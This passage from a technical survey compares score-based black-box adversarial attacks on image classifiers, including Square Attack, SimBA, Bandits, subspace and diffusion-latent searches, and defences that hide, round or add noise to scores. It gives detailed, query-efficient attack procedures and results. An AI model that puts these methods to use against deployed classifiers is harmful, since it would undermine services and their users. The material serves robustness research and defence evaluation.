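These success rates are not strictly comparable, because SimBA had no limit on the length of the change. Andriushchenko and colleagues later tested SimBA's low-frequency version with an L2 limit of 5. On ResNet-50, its success rate was 97.8% in the original test and 87.3% with the limit. With a step of 0.2, SimBA may reach a length of 5 after 625 kept steps, and it cannot undo any of them.

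Bandits did better in the later test, failing on only 6.8% of the ResNet-50 pictures, and now had a higher success rate than SimBA. Part of the improvement came from fixing an error in its published code, which had selected the test pictures without the normalisation the network expects. The same fix cut its L2 failure rate on VGG-16 from 17.2% to 10.2%. Differences of a few points between published attacks can therefore come from the test code.

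The later test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and a limit of 10,000 queries. Each entry in the table gives the failure rate, followed by the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks only.

| Budget | Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.05 | Bandits | 3.4% / 957 / 218 | 1.4% / 727 / 136 | 2.0% / 394 / 36 |
| L-infinity, 0.05 | SignHunter | 1.0% / 471 / 95 | 0.1% / 129 / 39 | 0.3% / 95 / 43 |
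| L-infinity, 0.05 | Square Attack | 0.3% / 197 / 24 | 0.0% / 73 / 11 | 0.0% / 31 / 1 |
| L2, 5 | Bandits | 9.8% / 1,486 / 660 | 6.8% / 939 / 392 | 10.2% / 511 / 196 |
| L2, 5 | SimBA, low-frequency | 35.5% / 651 / 564 | 12.7% / 582 / 467 | 7.9% / 452 / 360 |
| L2, 5 | Square Attack | 7.1% / 1,100 / 385 | 0.7% / 616 / 170 | 0.8% / 377 / 109 |

On the Inception v3 images where all the L2 attacks succeeded, SimBA needed 647 queries on average and Square Attack 352. SimBA's mean over its own successes is lower than Square Attack's only because SimBA failed on a third of the images, including most of the hard ones.

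Square Attack's median of 1 query on VGG-16 means that the initial random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the pictures, so an L-infinity budget of 0.05 is very generous for an undefended network. When Andriushchenko and colleagues cut the budget to 4/255, a little less than a third of that, Square Attack still succeeded on 99.7% of pictures for ResNet-50, but its mean rose from 73 queries to 652. In the linear model, the number of directions grows with (r/ε)², which would predict a tenfold increase in queries. The actual increase was ninefold on ResNet-50, about fourteenfold on VGG-16 and fivefold on Inception v3, where the attack also failed more often.

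Square Attack also led in targeted L-infinity attacks on Inception v3, with a mean of 4,584 queries, compared with 8,814 for SignHunter and 25,341 for Bandits. These runs replaced the margin with the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the scores of all the classes. With the margin, the strongest competing class kept changing, and Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that this made changes to the image partly cancel each other out. But in targeted L2 attacks, Square Attack failed on 33.5% of pictures, more than SimBA (25.5%) or Bandits (24.5%).

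Square Attack's lead was largest on a network with masked gradients, an MNIST network trained against L-infinity changes and then attacked with an L2 budget of 2. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 16.7%, compared with 59.8% for PGD with 100 restarts, 80.1% for Bandits, 87.6% for SimBA and 95.9% for SignHunter. SignHunter was weakest because its L2 version tries only the corners of a small box inside the L2 ball, which spreads the change evenly over the image, while good L2 attacks concentrate it in a few places.

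### Which design choices save queries

Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the parts of Square Attack one at a time, again on ResNet-50 with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. Every version succeeded on all the pictures, so their query counts are comparable.

| Shape of each change | Signs | Starting pattern | Mean queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | One per value | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
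| Scattered pixels | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per value | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all channels | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random values | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

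Grouping the changed pixels into a square reduces the number of queries the most. With one sign per channel, a square needs 73 queries, while the same number of scattered pixels needs 339. Using one sign per channel instead of one per value halves the queries for squares but reduces them by only 15% for scattered pixels, which have few changed neighbours to reinforce their effect. Both results are consistent with the gradient having the same sign over whole patches of the image.

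The stripes mostly help with easy images. They cut the median number of queries from 26 to 11, but the mean only from 91 to 73. A network is often sensitive to fine stripes, so a single query may be enough, but on harder images the search has to overwrite the stripes.

Over ten runs with different random draws, the mean varied by about 2 queries and the median by about 1, so even the gap between horizontal and vertical stripes on this network is probably not due to chance.

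The L2 version depends less on such choices. It needed a mean of 616 queries with the recommended pattern and between 650 and 696 with most alternatives. Only independent signs within the pattern did much worse, with a mean of 1,050 queries and a failure rate of 3.3%.

### Query counts in 2026

Newer tests often stop at 1,000 queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) reports undefended baselines on 1,000 random test images per dataset, with ResNet-18 as the target for CIFAR-10.

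| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Budget | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | L-infinity, 0.05 | 99.38% | 112 |
| SignHunter | L-infinity, 0.05 | 98.97% | 230 |
| Bandits | L-infinity, 0.05 | 98.03% | 186 |
| Square Attack | L2, 1.0 | 87.76% | 466 |
| Bandits | L2, 1.0 | 82.68% | 546 |

Under the L-infinity budget, all three attacks break nearly every image and differ mainly in how many queries they need. Square Attack averages 112 queries, less than 4% of the number of input dimensions (3,072).

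The attacks differ more on ImageNet. On ResNet-50, Square Attack succeeded on 99.47% of images with an average of 134 queries, while Bandits succeeded on 87.05% with an average of 252. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, Square Attack succeeded on 97.90% and Bandits on 76.46%. The argument for square windows was based on the small sliding filters of convolutional networks, which a transformer does not use in the same way. Square Attack's success on ViT-B/16 suggests that the windows work for a more general reason, perhaps because gradients are similar across neighbouring pixels.

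The mean of 134 queries on ResNet-50 is higher than the 73 that Andriushchenko and colleagues reported, even though the 2026 test had a lower query limit, which should reduce the mean by excluding the longest runs. The two tests must differ in some other way, possibly in the network's trained weights. The 2026 figures are useful for comparing attacks within that test, but the higher mean is not evidence that networks have become harder to attack.

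### Random search inside AutoAttack

Evaluators also use Square Attack on models whose gradients they can see. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed as a minimum test for new defences, runs four attacks in a row:

- APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss
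- APGD aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, with one run of 5,000 queries

Each attack receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four. Square Attack is included for networks whose gradients mislead the other three.

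Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks and also ran each attack separately on all the images. The table gives the remaining accuracy of six of these networks.

| Network | No attack | Best white-box attack | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained with extra data | 89.69% | 59.54% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, L2 budget of 0.5 | 91.08% | 72.91% | 83.10% | 72.91% |
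| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 63.4% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 98.53% | 90.57% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| CIFAR-10, k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| CIFAR-10, an ineffective defence | 93.79% | 0.53% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

On the first CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack alone broke about three-quarters as many images as the full suite. But the three attacks other than targeted APGD, including Square Attack, together broke only one image in 10,000 that targeted APGD had missed. Square Attack was much weaker than the white-box attacks on ImageNet and with the L2 budget.

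Among adversarially trained networks, those for MNIST were the exception. Square Attack matched or beat every white-box attack on all nine MNIST networks in the test. Andriushchenko and colleagues had found the same with a much larger budget of 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each. On one well-known MNIST network, they reduced the lowest known accuracy under attack from 93.33% to 92.58%.

The k-Winners-Take-All network has the misleading gradients that Lucas and colleagues exposed with their grid. Square Attack found many errors that gradient-based attacks had missed, because its proposals change the score by far more than the small jumps that disrupt PGD. Still, the network kept 18.50% accuracy against the four attacks together, while the slope-averaging attack designed for this defence had reduced similar networks to almost zero. So a failed score-based search does not prove that a network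 is robust.

In the bottom row, an evaluator who relied on Square Attack alone would have made the opposite mistake, crediting a nearly defenceless network with 71% accuracy.

For models with randomised outputs, AutoAttack modifies Square Attack to keep a proposal only if it lowers the average loss over 20 queries, and to stop after 1,000 proposals. Square Attack performed poorly in this setting. On one randomised CIFAR-10 classifier, it reduced accuracy from 90.99% to 79.32%, while APGD reduced it to 11.69%.

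In *Less is More* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each stage of AutoAttack adds on newer defences. They tested a sparse ResNet-18 with masked gradients and three adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The table shows the attack success rate after each stage and the average number of queries per image, including gradient computations, before and after adding Square Attack.

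| Network | APGD | + targeted APGD | + FAB | + Square Attack | Queries before | Queries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 3,290 | 6,683 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 2,859 | 5,792 |
| XCiT-L12, a transformer | 40.3% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 41.9% | 2,848 | 5,755 |
| Sparse ResNet-18, masked gradients | 64.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 86.5% | 1,267 | 1,818 |

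Square Attack broke no additional images on the three adversarially trained networks, but it doubled the number of queries because every surviving image used all 5,000. Melis and colleagues repeated the test with random starting points, with averaging over random transformations, and with an L2 budget. In all these settings, Square Attack broke at most one additional image in 1,000 on these networks, compared with 96 to 109 on the network with masked gradients.

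Melis and colleagues question whether the last two stages are worth the computation on models that do not mask their gradients. An evaluator usually cannot know in advance whether a new defence masks its gradients, but a small sample would often settle it with far fewer queries. On the sparse network, 244 images survived the white-box attacks, and Square Attack broke 109 of them, or 45%. Had it been run on only 20 randomly chosen survivors, the chance of it breaking none would have been less than one in 100,000. At 5,000 queries each, 20 images take at most 100,000 queries, about a thirty-fourth of the number used in the full run on the WideResNet.

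## Controlled comparisons: shrinking the space to be searched

Square Attack saves queries by changing neighbouring pixels together, but it can still reach most patterns as its windows shrink. An attacker can rule out most patterns before the first query by searching only a small subspace. This helps only if the subspace captures a larger share of the model's gradient than a random subspace of the same size would.

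The linear model shows why. Let c be the fraction of the gradient's length that lies inside a K-dimensional subspace. If the attacker tries T random orthonormal directions inside it and keeps the better sign of each, the margin falls by

c · ε‖g‖ · √(2T / (πK))

so the attack needs about (π/2) · (K/c²) · (r/ε)² directions. The formula for the whole image had D in place of K/c². In a random subspace c² averages K/D, so K/c² equals D and the attacker saves nothing. The attacker also loses reach, because no search inside the subspace can succeed unless cε is at least r.

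*Spanning attack* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested a random subspace as a control. The attack estimated gradients from random directions and was run against ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with an L2 budget of 12.3 and up to 10,000 queries. The unrestricted attack succeeded on 97.1% of pictures with a mean of 590 queries. Inside a subspace spanned by images of pure noise, it succeeded on 96.0% with a mean of 654. The success rate held up only because the budget was so large. By the subspace rule, a budget of 12.3 in 1,000 random dimensions works like one of 1.0 over the whole image, which was still enough for most pictures.

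### Low-frequency patterns

Attackers most often choose smooth patterns, which they build with the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The DCT, which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites a picture as a weighted sum of cosine waves. In a picture with d pixels on each side, the wave with frequencies j and k has, up to a constant, the value

cos[π(a + ½)j / d] · cos[π(b + ½)k / d]

at row a and column b. Low frequencies give broad, smooth patterns and high ones give fine detail. The attacker draws random weights for the lowest frequencies, sets all the others to zero, and transforms the result back into pixels. With a fraction f of the frequencies on each side, this leaves 3(fd)² dimensions for a colour picture.

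Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, argued that networks should be sensitive to low-frequency patterns because most of a photograph's content is in its low frequencies. To see how restricting perturbations to these patterns affects an attack, they ran Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack inside the low-frequency subspace. The lengths below are converted from their average squared errors.

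| Frequencies kept per side | Dimensions | Success rate | Typical L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 (all) | 150,528 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 28 | 2,352 | 100% | 3.2 |
| 14 | 588 | 95.5% | 4.9 |
| 7 | 147 | 56.0% | 4.8 |

The attack needed changes only 1.6 times as long when it was restricted to a low-frequency subspace with a 64th of the dimensions, while a random subspace of that size would need changes eight times as long. With 147 dimensions, it failed on 44% of pictures even with access to the gradient, so more queries would not have helped a black-box attacker much. Guo, Frank and Weinberger also cite a finding by Sharma, Ding and Brubaker that attacks restricted to high frequencies do not gain in the same way, so fewer dimensions alone do not explain the benefit.

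The reductions in queries were smaller than one would expect from these figures. In targeted attacks with NES, the method of Ilyas and colleagues, the low-frequency version cut the median from 22,389 queries to 12,444 and raised the success rate from 94.7% to 98.6%. It kept half the frequencies along each side of the image, or 37,632 dimensions, so it could have reduced queries by at most a factor of four even if the subspace had contained the whole gradient. A label-only attack with smaller subspaces achieved a proportionally larger reduction, from a median of 4,020 queries to 1,128.

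Li, Ji and colleagues, in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020), compared several subspaces in one test, attacking 1,000 ImageNet pictures with an L2 budget of 5 and only 2,000 queries per picture. The last column counts each failure as 2,000 queries.

| Attack | Success, ResNet-50 | Success, VGG-16 | Success, Inception v3 | Mean queries, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, all pixels | 52.0% | 60.7% | 26.1% | 1,521 |
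| NES, random projection | 50.7% | 59.0% | 25.1% | 1,511 |
| NES, low frequencies | 79.2% | 78.3% | 48.7% | 1,125 |
| Bandits, all pixels | 54.1% | 62.9% | 34.0% | 1,306 |
| Bandits, tiles | 74.7% | 78.6% | 55.9% | 970 |
| Bandits, low frequencies | 78.3% | 79.5% | 56.8% | 867 |

The random projection again changed almost nothing, while searching only low frequencies raised NES's success rate by 18 to 27 percentage points. The low-frequency subspaces had 1,500 dimensions for ResNet-50, 2,000 for VGG-16 and 4,000 for Inception v3. Li, Ji and colleagues chose these sizes using 100 other pictures. The attack failed more often with too few dimensions and used more queries with too many.

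Fewer dimensions also let the attacker learn from past steps. In their own attack, each step raises, lowers or leaves alone the weight of every wave. The attacker counts how often each choice for each wave coincided with a lower loss, and favours the choices with the best record. Compared with random choices in the same subspace, this cut the mean number of queries on ResNet-50 from 790 to 668 and raised the success rate from 82.9% to 84.8%. Such counts are practical for 1,500 waves, but with 150,528 pixel values and 2,000 queries, most of them would provide very little information.

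Low-frequency search has also spread to label-only attacks. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Attacks* (2020) tested it on ResNet-50 with 1,000 queries per picture, and smooth waves succeeded significantly more often than a similar number of random vectors. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), which uses scores, keeps a quarter of the frequencies along each side of the image, or 9,408 dimensions.

### Tiles of equal-valued pixels

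A simpler way to get smooth changes is to divide the picture into tiles and change all the pixels in a tile together. The tiled version of Bandits in the table above uses a 50 by 50 grid of tiles in each colour channel. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this reduces the search from 150,528 dimensions to 7,500, or about 5%. Each tile is four or five pixels wide and covers about 20 values.

The attacker can no longer make any change that varies within a tile, such as changing a single pixel, alternating pixels in a checkerboard, or placing an edge that cuts through a tile. This also rules out the one-pixel stripes that Square Attack starts with and any pattern that repeats in fewer than about nine pixels.

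The cost depends on how similar the gradient is across a tile, because a tile responds only to the average of its 20 gradient entries. If ρ is the typical correlation between two entries in the same tile, the tiles keep a share

c² = (1 + 19ρ) / 20

of the gradient's squared length. With ρ = 0 this is 1/20, the same as for a random subspace of 7,500 dimensions. With ρ = 1 the tiles keep everything. The number of queries falls by a factor of 1 + 19ρ.

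If ρ is 0.2, then c is 0.49 and the attacker needs 4.8 times fewer queries, but an L2 budget of 5 works like a budget of 2.4. The table shows the results for two images in the linear model.

| Shortest adversarial change | Directions needed, all pixels | Directions needed, tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 9,500 | about 2,000 |
| 3 | about 85,000 | out of reach |

With tiles, an attack on the first picture just fits within 2,000 queries. An attack on the second becomes impossible, but it needed 85,000 queries without tiles, so it would have failed under that limit anyway. This is probably why tiles raised the success rate of Bandits by 16 to 22 points under the limit of 2,000 queries. With unlimited queries, tiles would prevent some attacks that could otherwise succeed.

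Tiles help less on small pictures. In *Subspace Attack* (2019), Yan, Guo and Zhang used tiles for ImageNet but not for CIFAR-10, where they saw no improvement. A tile five pixels wide covers about a sixth of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture, so it often overlaps several parts of the object.

### Grids that split as the search stalls

No single subspace size works best for every image. When Guo, Frank and Weinberger had their label-only attack search a subspace with a fixed number of frequencies, larger subspaces made fast progress at first and then stalled, while smaller ones were slower but eventually found smaller changes to the image. They got the best results by running several sizes in parallel on each image and repeatedly dropping the worse half.

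A coarse-to-fine search moves between resolutions within a single run. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can start with tiles 32 pixels wide, which leaves 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 signs to choose. The attacker flips one tile at a time and keeps each flip that lowers the loss. When no flip helps, the attacker splits every tile into four smaller tiles with the same sign and continues. The split doesn't change the image, so the attacker keeps all the progress made.

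The number of signs grows from 147 to 588, 2,352, 9,408, 37,632 and 150,528. The coarse stages add few queries, since one pass over each of the first three grids takes 3,087 queries, only 735 more than a pass over the third grid alone. Unlike a search with fixed tiles, this one never permanently excludes a direction, so it fails on a picture only when the queries run out while the tiles are still too coarse.

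SignHunter works similarly, but it splits its blocks after every pass, whether or not the search has stalled. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, it needed far fewer queries than the tiled version of Bandits. That comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting, because SignHunter also tests signs directly, whereas Bandits estimates a gradient.

### Gradients of other models

Searching only smooth patterns relies on a general assumption about what gradients look like. An attacker who has other models for the same task can instead compute those models' gradients for the image under attack and search the subspace they span. Yan and colleagues compared this with searching random subspaces in two experiments on a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, using Bandits as the search method in both.

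In their first experiment, Yan and colleagues drew m random orthogonal directions for each of 1,000 pictures, kept them fixed throughout the attack, and allowed up to 2,000 queries. Above about 500 directions, the failure rate and the number of queries hardly changed. With 2,000 directions the attack failed on about 10% of pictures, much as it did with all 3,072. Yan and colleagues took this to mean that the problem has fewer dimensions than the picture has values. The linear model could also explain the result, because a random subspace of 500 dimensions still holds about 0.4 of the gradient's length. That is enough for any picture where the perturbation budget is at least two and a half times what is needed. The random subspaces also did not meaningfully reduce the number of queries, as the linear model predicts.

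The second experiment used subspaces spanned by the gradients of nine reference models (AlexNet, four VGG networks and four small ResNets), added one at a time. Each subspace was compared with one spanned by the same number of random directions. The attack failed clearly less often in the subspaces spanned by gradients.

They also measured how much of the target's true gradient each subspace missed. They scaled the gradient to length one, subtracted its projection onto the subspace, and took the squared length of the remainder, 1 − c². Nine random directions miss 99.7% of the squared length on average. The reference gradients missed less, and the failure rate was high where the missing part was large. The linear model predicts this link, because the attack can succeed only on pictures whose shortest adversarial change is at most cε, so a larger c lets it succeed on more pictures.

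The gradients of different models are nearly at right angles to one another, so each new one adds to c². If each of the nine had a cosine of only 0.1 with the true gradient, together they would give c = 0.3, compared with 0.05 for nine random directions.

The comparison favours the reference gradients because Yan and colleagues recomputed them at every step, as the picture changed, but left the random directions fixed. Over a whole attack, the search with gradients therefore covered many more than nine directions. The measurement of the missing part does not have this problem, since it compares both subspaces directly with the gradient.

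The full attack picks one reference model at random for each step. It uses two queries to check whether adding or subtracting that model's gradient improves the current estimate, then takes a PGD step. Searching all five gradients at once gave almost the same results and took much longer to compute. To reach directions outside the subspace, the attack uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the reference model and so produces a slightly different gradient each time. Adding random vectors to the subspace instead did not help much.

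The next table shows how failures depend on the reference models. Mean queries are for successful attacks only.

| Training pictures for the reference models | Maximum dropout | Mean queries | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000, the same as the target's | 0 | 59 | 1.4% |
| 50,000, the same as the target's | 0.5 | 111 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 others | 0 | 239 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 others | 0.5 | 212 | 0.3% |
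| 2,000 others | 0 | 519 | 9.6% |
| 2,000 others | 0.5 | 392 | 0.3% |

With poor reference models, attacks needed more queries and failed more often, and dropout prevented most of these failures. Attackers save the most queries when they have the target's training data, but few have it.

On Inception v3, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the attack needed 462 queries on average and failed on 1.1% of pictures, compared with 887 and 4.2% for Bandits. Square Attack did better still in tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which used the same network type, budget and query limit and gave similar results for Bandits. So the reference models, trained on 75,000 labelled pictures, improved Bandits but did not make it as good as Square Attack, a random search with well-chosen shapes.

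### A subspace learned from gradients

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect small subspaces to work. In a locally linear model with C classes, each class score has its own gradient, and the shortest adversarial change is a multiple of the difference between two of these gradients, so it lies in a space of at most C dimensions (1,000 for ImageNet). But every picture has its own gradients, which a black-box attacker can't compute, so the proof does not provide a subspace the attacker could use.

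The attacker learns a smaller search space by training. The attacker computes the gradients of a reference model on about 9,000 pictures and uses explanation methods to mark the parts that matter most to the model's decision. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns to reproduce these gradients. During the attack, its second half turns short random vectors into full-size changes to the picture. Because this step is not linear, the changes do not form a subspace in the strict sense.

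Liu and colleagues tried this with Bandits on 100 pictures per dataset, with up to 10,000 queries, and measured the smallest L2 budget at which each attack succeeded. The median budget fell from 11.18 to about 2.7 on a set of bird photographs, and from 10.55 to about 4.0 on ImageNet. With the budget fixed at 2, the ImageNet model still classified about 84% of pictures correctly, compared with 98% under ordinary Bandits.

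The Bandits baseline looks weak. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, it fooled ResNet-50 on over 90% of images with a perturbation budget of 5. Different target networks probably account for part of the difference, but the improvement may still be smaller against a well-tuned attack.

Their other tests use only the predicted label, but they show how the choice of subspace affects the attack. Restricting the search to 9,024 dimensions, found by applying principal component analysis (a linear method) to the same gradients, worked about as well as not restricting it. Learning the subspace from pictures in a different domain still helped. Against the bird classifier, the median change was 0.58 when the attacker had learned from ImageNet, 0.75 from faces, 0.79 from cars, and 1.81 without a subspace.

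### Subspaces spanned by unlabelled pictures

Wang and colleagues take their search directions from pictures instead of gradients, so their attacker needs neither labels nor a reference model. The attacker collects up to 1,000 pictures, turns them into orthonormal directions, and draws every random change as a weighted sum of these directions. This reduces the search space from 150,528 dimensions to at most 1,000.

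The idea comes from simpler classifiers. In a linear support vector machine, the weight vector that separates the classes is a weighted sum of training pictures, and the shortest adversarial change runs along that vector. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for nearest-neighbour classifiers. Whether it holds for neural networks is an open question.

On ResNet-50, using the pictures cut the attack's average number of queries from 590 to 330 and raised its success rate from 97.1% to 99.1%. The average fell from 390 to 261 on VGG-16 and from 528 to 272 on DenseNet-121, with slightly higher success rates on both. About 400 pictures were enough to beat the unrestricted attack.

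The choice of photographs mattered little. Those from only 50 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, or from the photo-sharing site Flickr, worked as well as a random sample of ImageNet. Noise images made the attack slightly worse, so the benefit must come from structure that photographs share. Dropping the 200 directions along which the photographs varied most reduced the mean number of queries further, to 299, while dropping the 200 along which they varied least raised it to 354. Wang and colleagues see this as support for the view that adversarial changes tend to point away from the patterns of natural pictures.

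### The latent space of a generative model

A generative model can also supply the smaller space. It turns a short list of numbers, the latent, into a picture, and the attacker searches over the latent. Early versions used an autoencoder. Yan and colleagues list published results for targeted attacks on a small CIFAR-10 network. ZOO needed 10,784 queries on average without an autoencoder and 5,378 with one. A later attack, AutoZOOM, needed 835 when it enlarged a small pattern to full size and 345 with an autoencoder.

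In November 2026, *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* applied the idea to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures by removing noise in steps. Its latent for a 224-by-224 picture has 4 × 28 × 28 = 3,136 numbers, about a 48th of the number of pixel values. The attack works as follows:

1. Convert the picture to its latent, and run the diffusion model in reverse for five steps to add noise.
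2. Search for a change to the latent that raises the attacked network's probability for the most likely wrong class, using up to 120 queries.
3. Remove one step of noise, and search again.
4. Repeat until all five steps of noise are gone, and convert the latent back into a picture.

The six searches use at most 720 queries and reduced average accuracy across eleven ImageNet networks from 89.4% to 12.1%. The strongest transfer attack, which prepares its images on another model, left accuracy at 17.7%. Transfer attacks don't query the target model, so the comparison shows what 720 queries add. With 360 queries, the latent attack left accuracy at 21.3%, so it did worse than the transfer attack.

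The best search method differed between latent space and pixel space. In latent space, the 12.1% accuracy came from a gradient estimator that moves all the values at once. With the same number of queries, Square Attack left 24.1% accuracy and SimBA left 70.8%. SimBA changes one value at a time, so with 120 queries it can try only a small part of the 3,136 values before the next step begins.

These results are not comparable with those under a norm budget on pixels, because each search may move every latent value by up to 0.1 but nothing limits how far the pixels move in the final picture. The average signal-to-noise ratio between the attacked and original pictures was 23.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 17 brightness steps per value and an L2 distance of about 27. The usual L2 budget on ImageNet is 5, and the usual L-infinity budget of 0.05 allows no value to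 move by more than 13 steps.

Much of this difference probably comes from passing the picture through the diffusion model rather than from the search. SimBA fooled the networks on few pictures, yet its changes still had an L2 norm of about 23. People may notice these changes less than pixel noise of the same norm, because they mostly affect fine textures. But searching the smaller space did not reduce the number of queries needed. On ResNet-50, the attack left accuracy at 10.3% after 720 queries, while Square Attack, working directly on the pixels under an L-infinity budget of 0.05, fooled the network on nearly every picture with an average of 134 queries.

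## Defence experiments: scores that are hidden, noisy or distorted

Square Attack needs only about a hundred queries on an undefended network because every answer contains accurate probabilities. A company that sells access to a model can withhold some of these scores, round them, add noise or make them misleading, all without retraining it. Testing the attack against each measure shows how much of its efficiency comes from the scores.

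### Withholding scores

The targeted attacks of Ilyas and colleagues needed about four times as many queries when the model returned only the top class and its probability, and about 230 times as many when it returned only the label.

When only the top class is visible, an attacker who wants a cat photograph labelled "dog" learns nothing about "dog" from pictures the model labels "cat". The attack therefore starts from a picture of a dog and moves it as close to the cat photograph as it can while the top label stays "dog". It then uses estimated gradients to raise the probability of "dog", so that it can move the picture closer again. The attack succeeds once the picture is within the perturbation budget of the cat photograph.

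The label-only version works the same way, but replaces the missing probability with the share of randomly noised copies of the current picture that the model still labels "dog". A high share suggests that the picture is well inside the "dog" region. Measuring the share precisely takes many queries. When it is near 50%, the attacker needs about 5,000 noisy copies of each of two pictures before a difference of one percentage point between them is as large as its standard error.

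Label-only attacks have improved since 2018 but still do much worse than attacks that use full scores. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded on 20% of pictures within 10,000 queries, while attacks with full scores succeeded on nearly all. Their version of Square Attack for services that return only the top class's score exceeded 30%, but still mostly did worse than a label-only attack. An attacker who also sees the top score should be able to do at least as well as one who sees only the label, so the result reflects how little work has gone into top-score attacks. A defender who returns only the top score can't count on these attacks staying weak.

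### Rounding scores

Rounding can hide a small improvement from the attacker, but it can't make an improvement look like a setback. It hides more when the model is more confident. With two classes and a logit margin m, the probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). If the service returns two decimals, moving the displayed probability by 0.01 takes a change in m of about 0.04 when the probability is near 50%, and about 1 when it is near 99%. Above 99.5% the service returns 1.00, and the attacker sees no change until m falls below 5.3.

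Rounding therefore hinders the start of a search much more than the end. It should also hurt SimBA, which changes one pixel value at a time, more than Square Attack, whose early changes cover thousands of values. If the displayed score stays at 1.00, an attacker can still add heavy noise to the picture, as in the label-only method, and compare how often the score drops.

### Noise in the input

*Random Noise Defense*, or RND, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every picture before the network sees it. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, argue that its strength depends on the ratio between the defender's noise ν and the attacker's step μ. When the attacker compares a picture x with a changed version x + μu, the difference in the returned scores is

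f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are separate draws of the defender's noise. In a locally linear model with gradient g, this equals μ(g · u) + ν g · (v₁ − v₂). The attacker wants to know the sign of the first term, and the second term can reverse it. If u is also Gaussian, the attacker reads the sign correctly with probability

1/2 + (1/π) · arctan(μ / (√2 ν))

The figure is 96% when the defender's noise is a tenth of the attacker's step, 70% when they are equal, and 61% when the noise is twice the step.

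Qin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of queries needed by attacks that estimate the gradient. The bound grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)², so it is about six times larger at a ratio of 1 than without noise, and about fifteen times larger at a ratio of 2. As *Dashed Line Defense* objects, an upper bound shows how many queries are enough for the attacker, while a defender would want to know the minimum the attacker needs.

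Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that even a small amount of noise could "neutralize most query-based attacks". The attacker can respond with larger steps. Qin and colleagues found that NES, which estimates the gradient from random nudges, almost never failed when the noise scale ν and the step size μ were both 0.01. But larger steps make the gradient estimates less accurate. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8% and that of Bandits from 5.0% to 25.7%.

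Square Attack has a similar difficulty because its windows shrink during the search. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, a window of 50 by 50 pixels changes up to 7,500 values by 0.1 each, for an L2 change of up to 8.7. In the linear model, and ignoring any similarity between neighbouring gradient entries, this typically affects the score more than input noise of 0.01 does. A window of 3 by 3 pixels changes only 27 values, and its typical effect is about a tenth of the noise's. The attack can therefore still detect the effects of large early steps, but the noise hides most of the effects of the fine corrections at the end.

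The defender can add only so much noise, because the network has to recognise the noisy picture. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, *Random Logit Scaling* reports that noise of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 0.78 points and noise of 0.02 lowered it by 3.44 points. Qin and colleagues recover some of the lost accuracy by briefly retraining the network on noisy pictures. Adding input noise to an adversarially trained network raised its accuracy under Square Attack by up to 23.1%.

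### Noise in the scores

A defender can instead add noise to the logits, which leaves the network itself undisturbed. Boundary Defense, for example, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two noisy margins then has a standard deviation of 2, so when an attacker's step lowers the true margin by 0.1, the noisy margin falls in only 52% of comparisons. The noise can still change the label when the two highest logits are close.

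Random Logit Scaling, the defence introduced in the 2026 paper of that name, avoids this by multiplying all the logits by one random positive number m, drawn afresh for every query. The ratio between any two probabilities becomes

p′_i / p′_j = (p_i / p_j)^m

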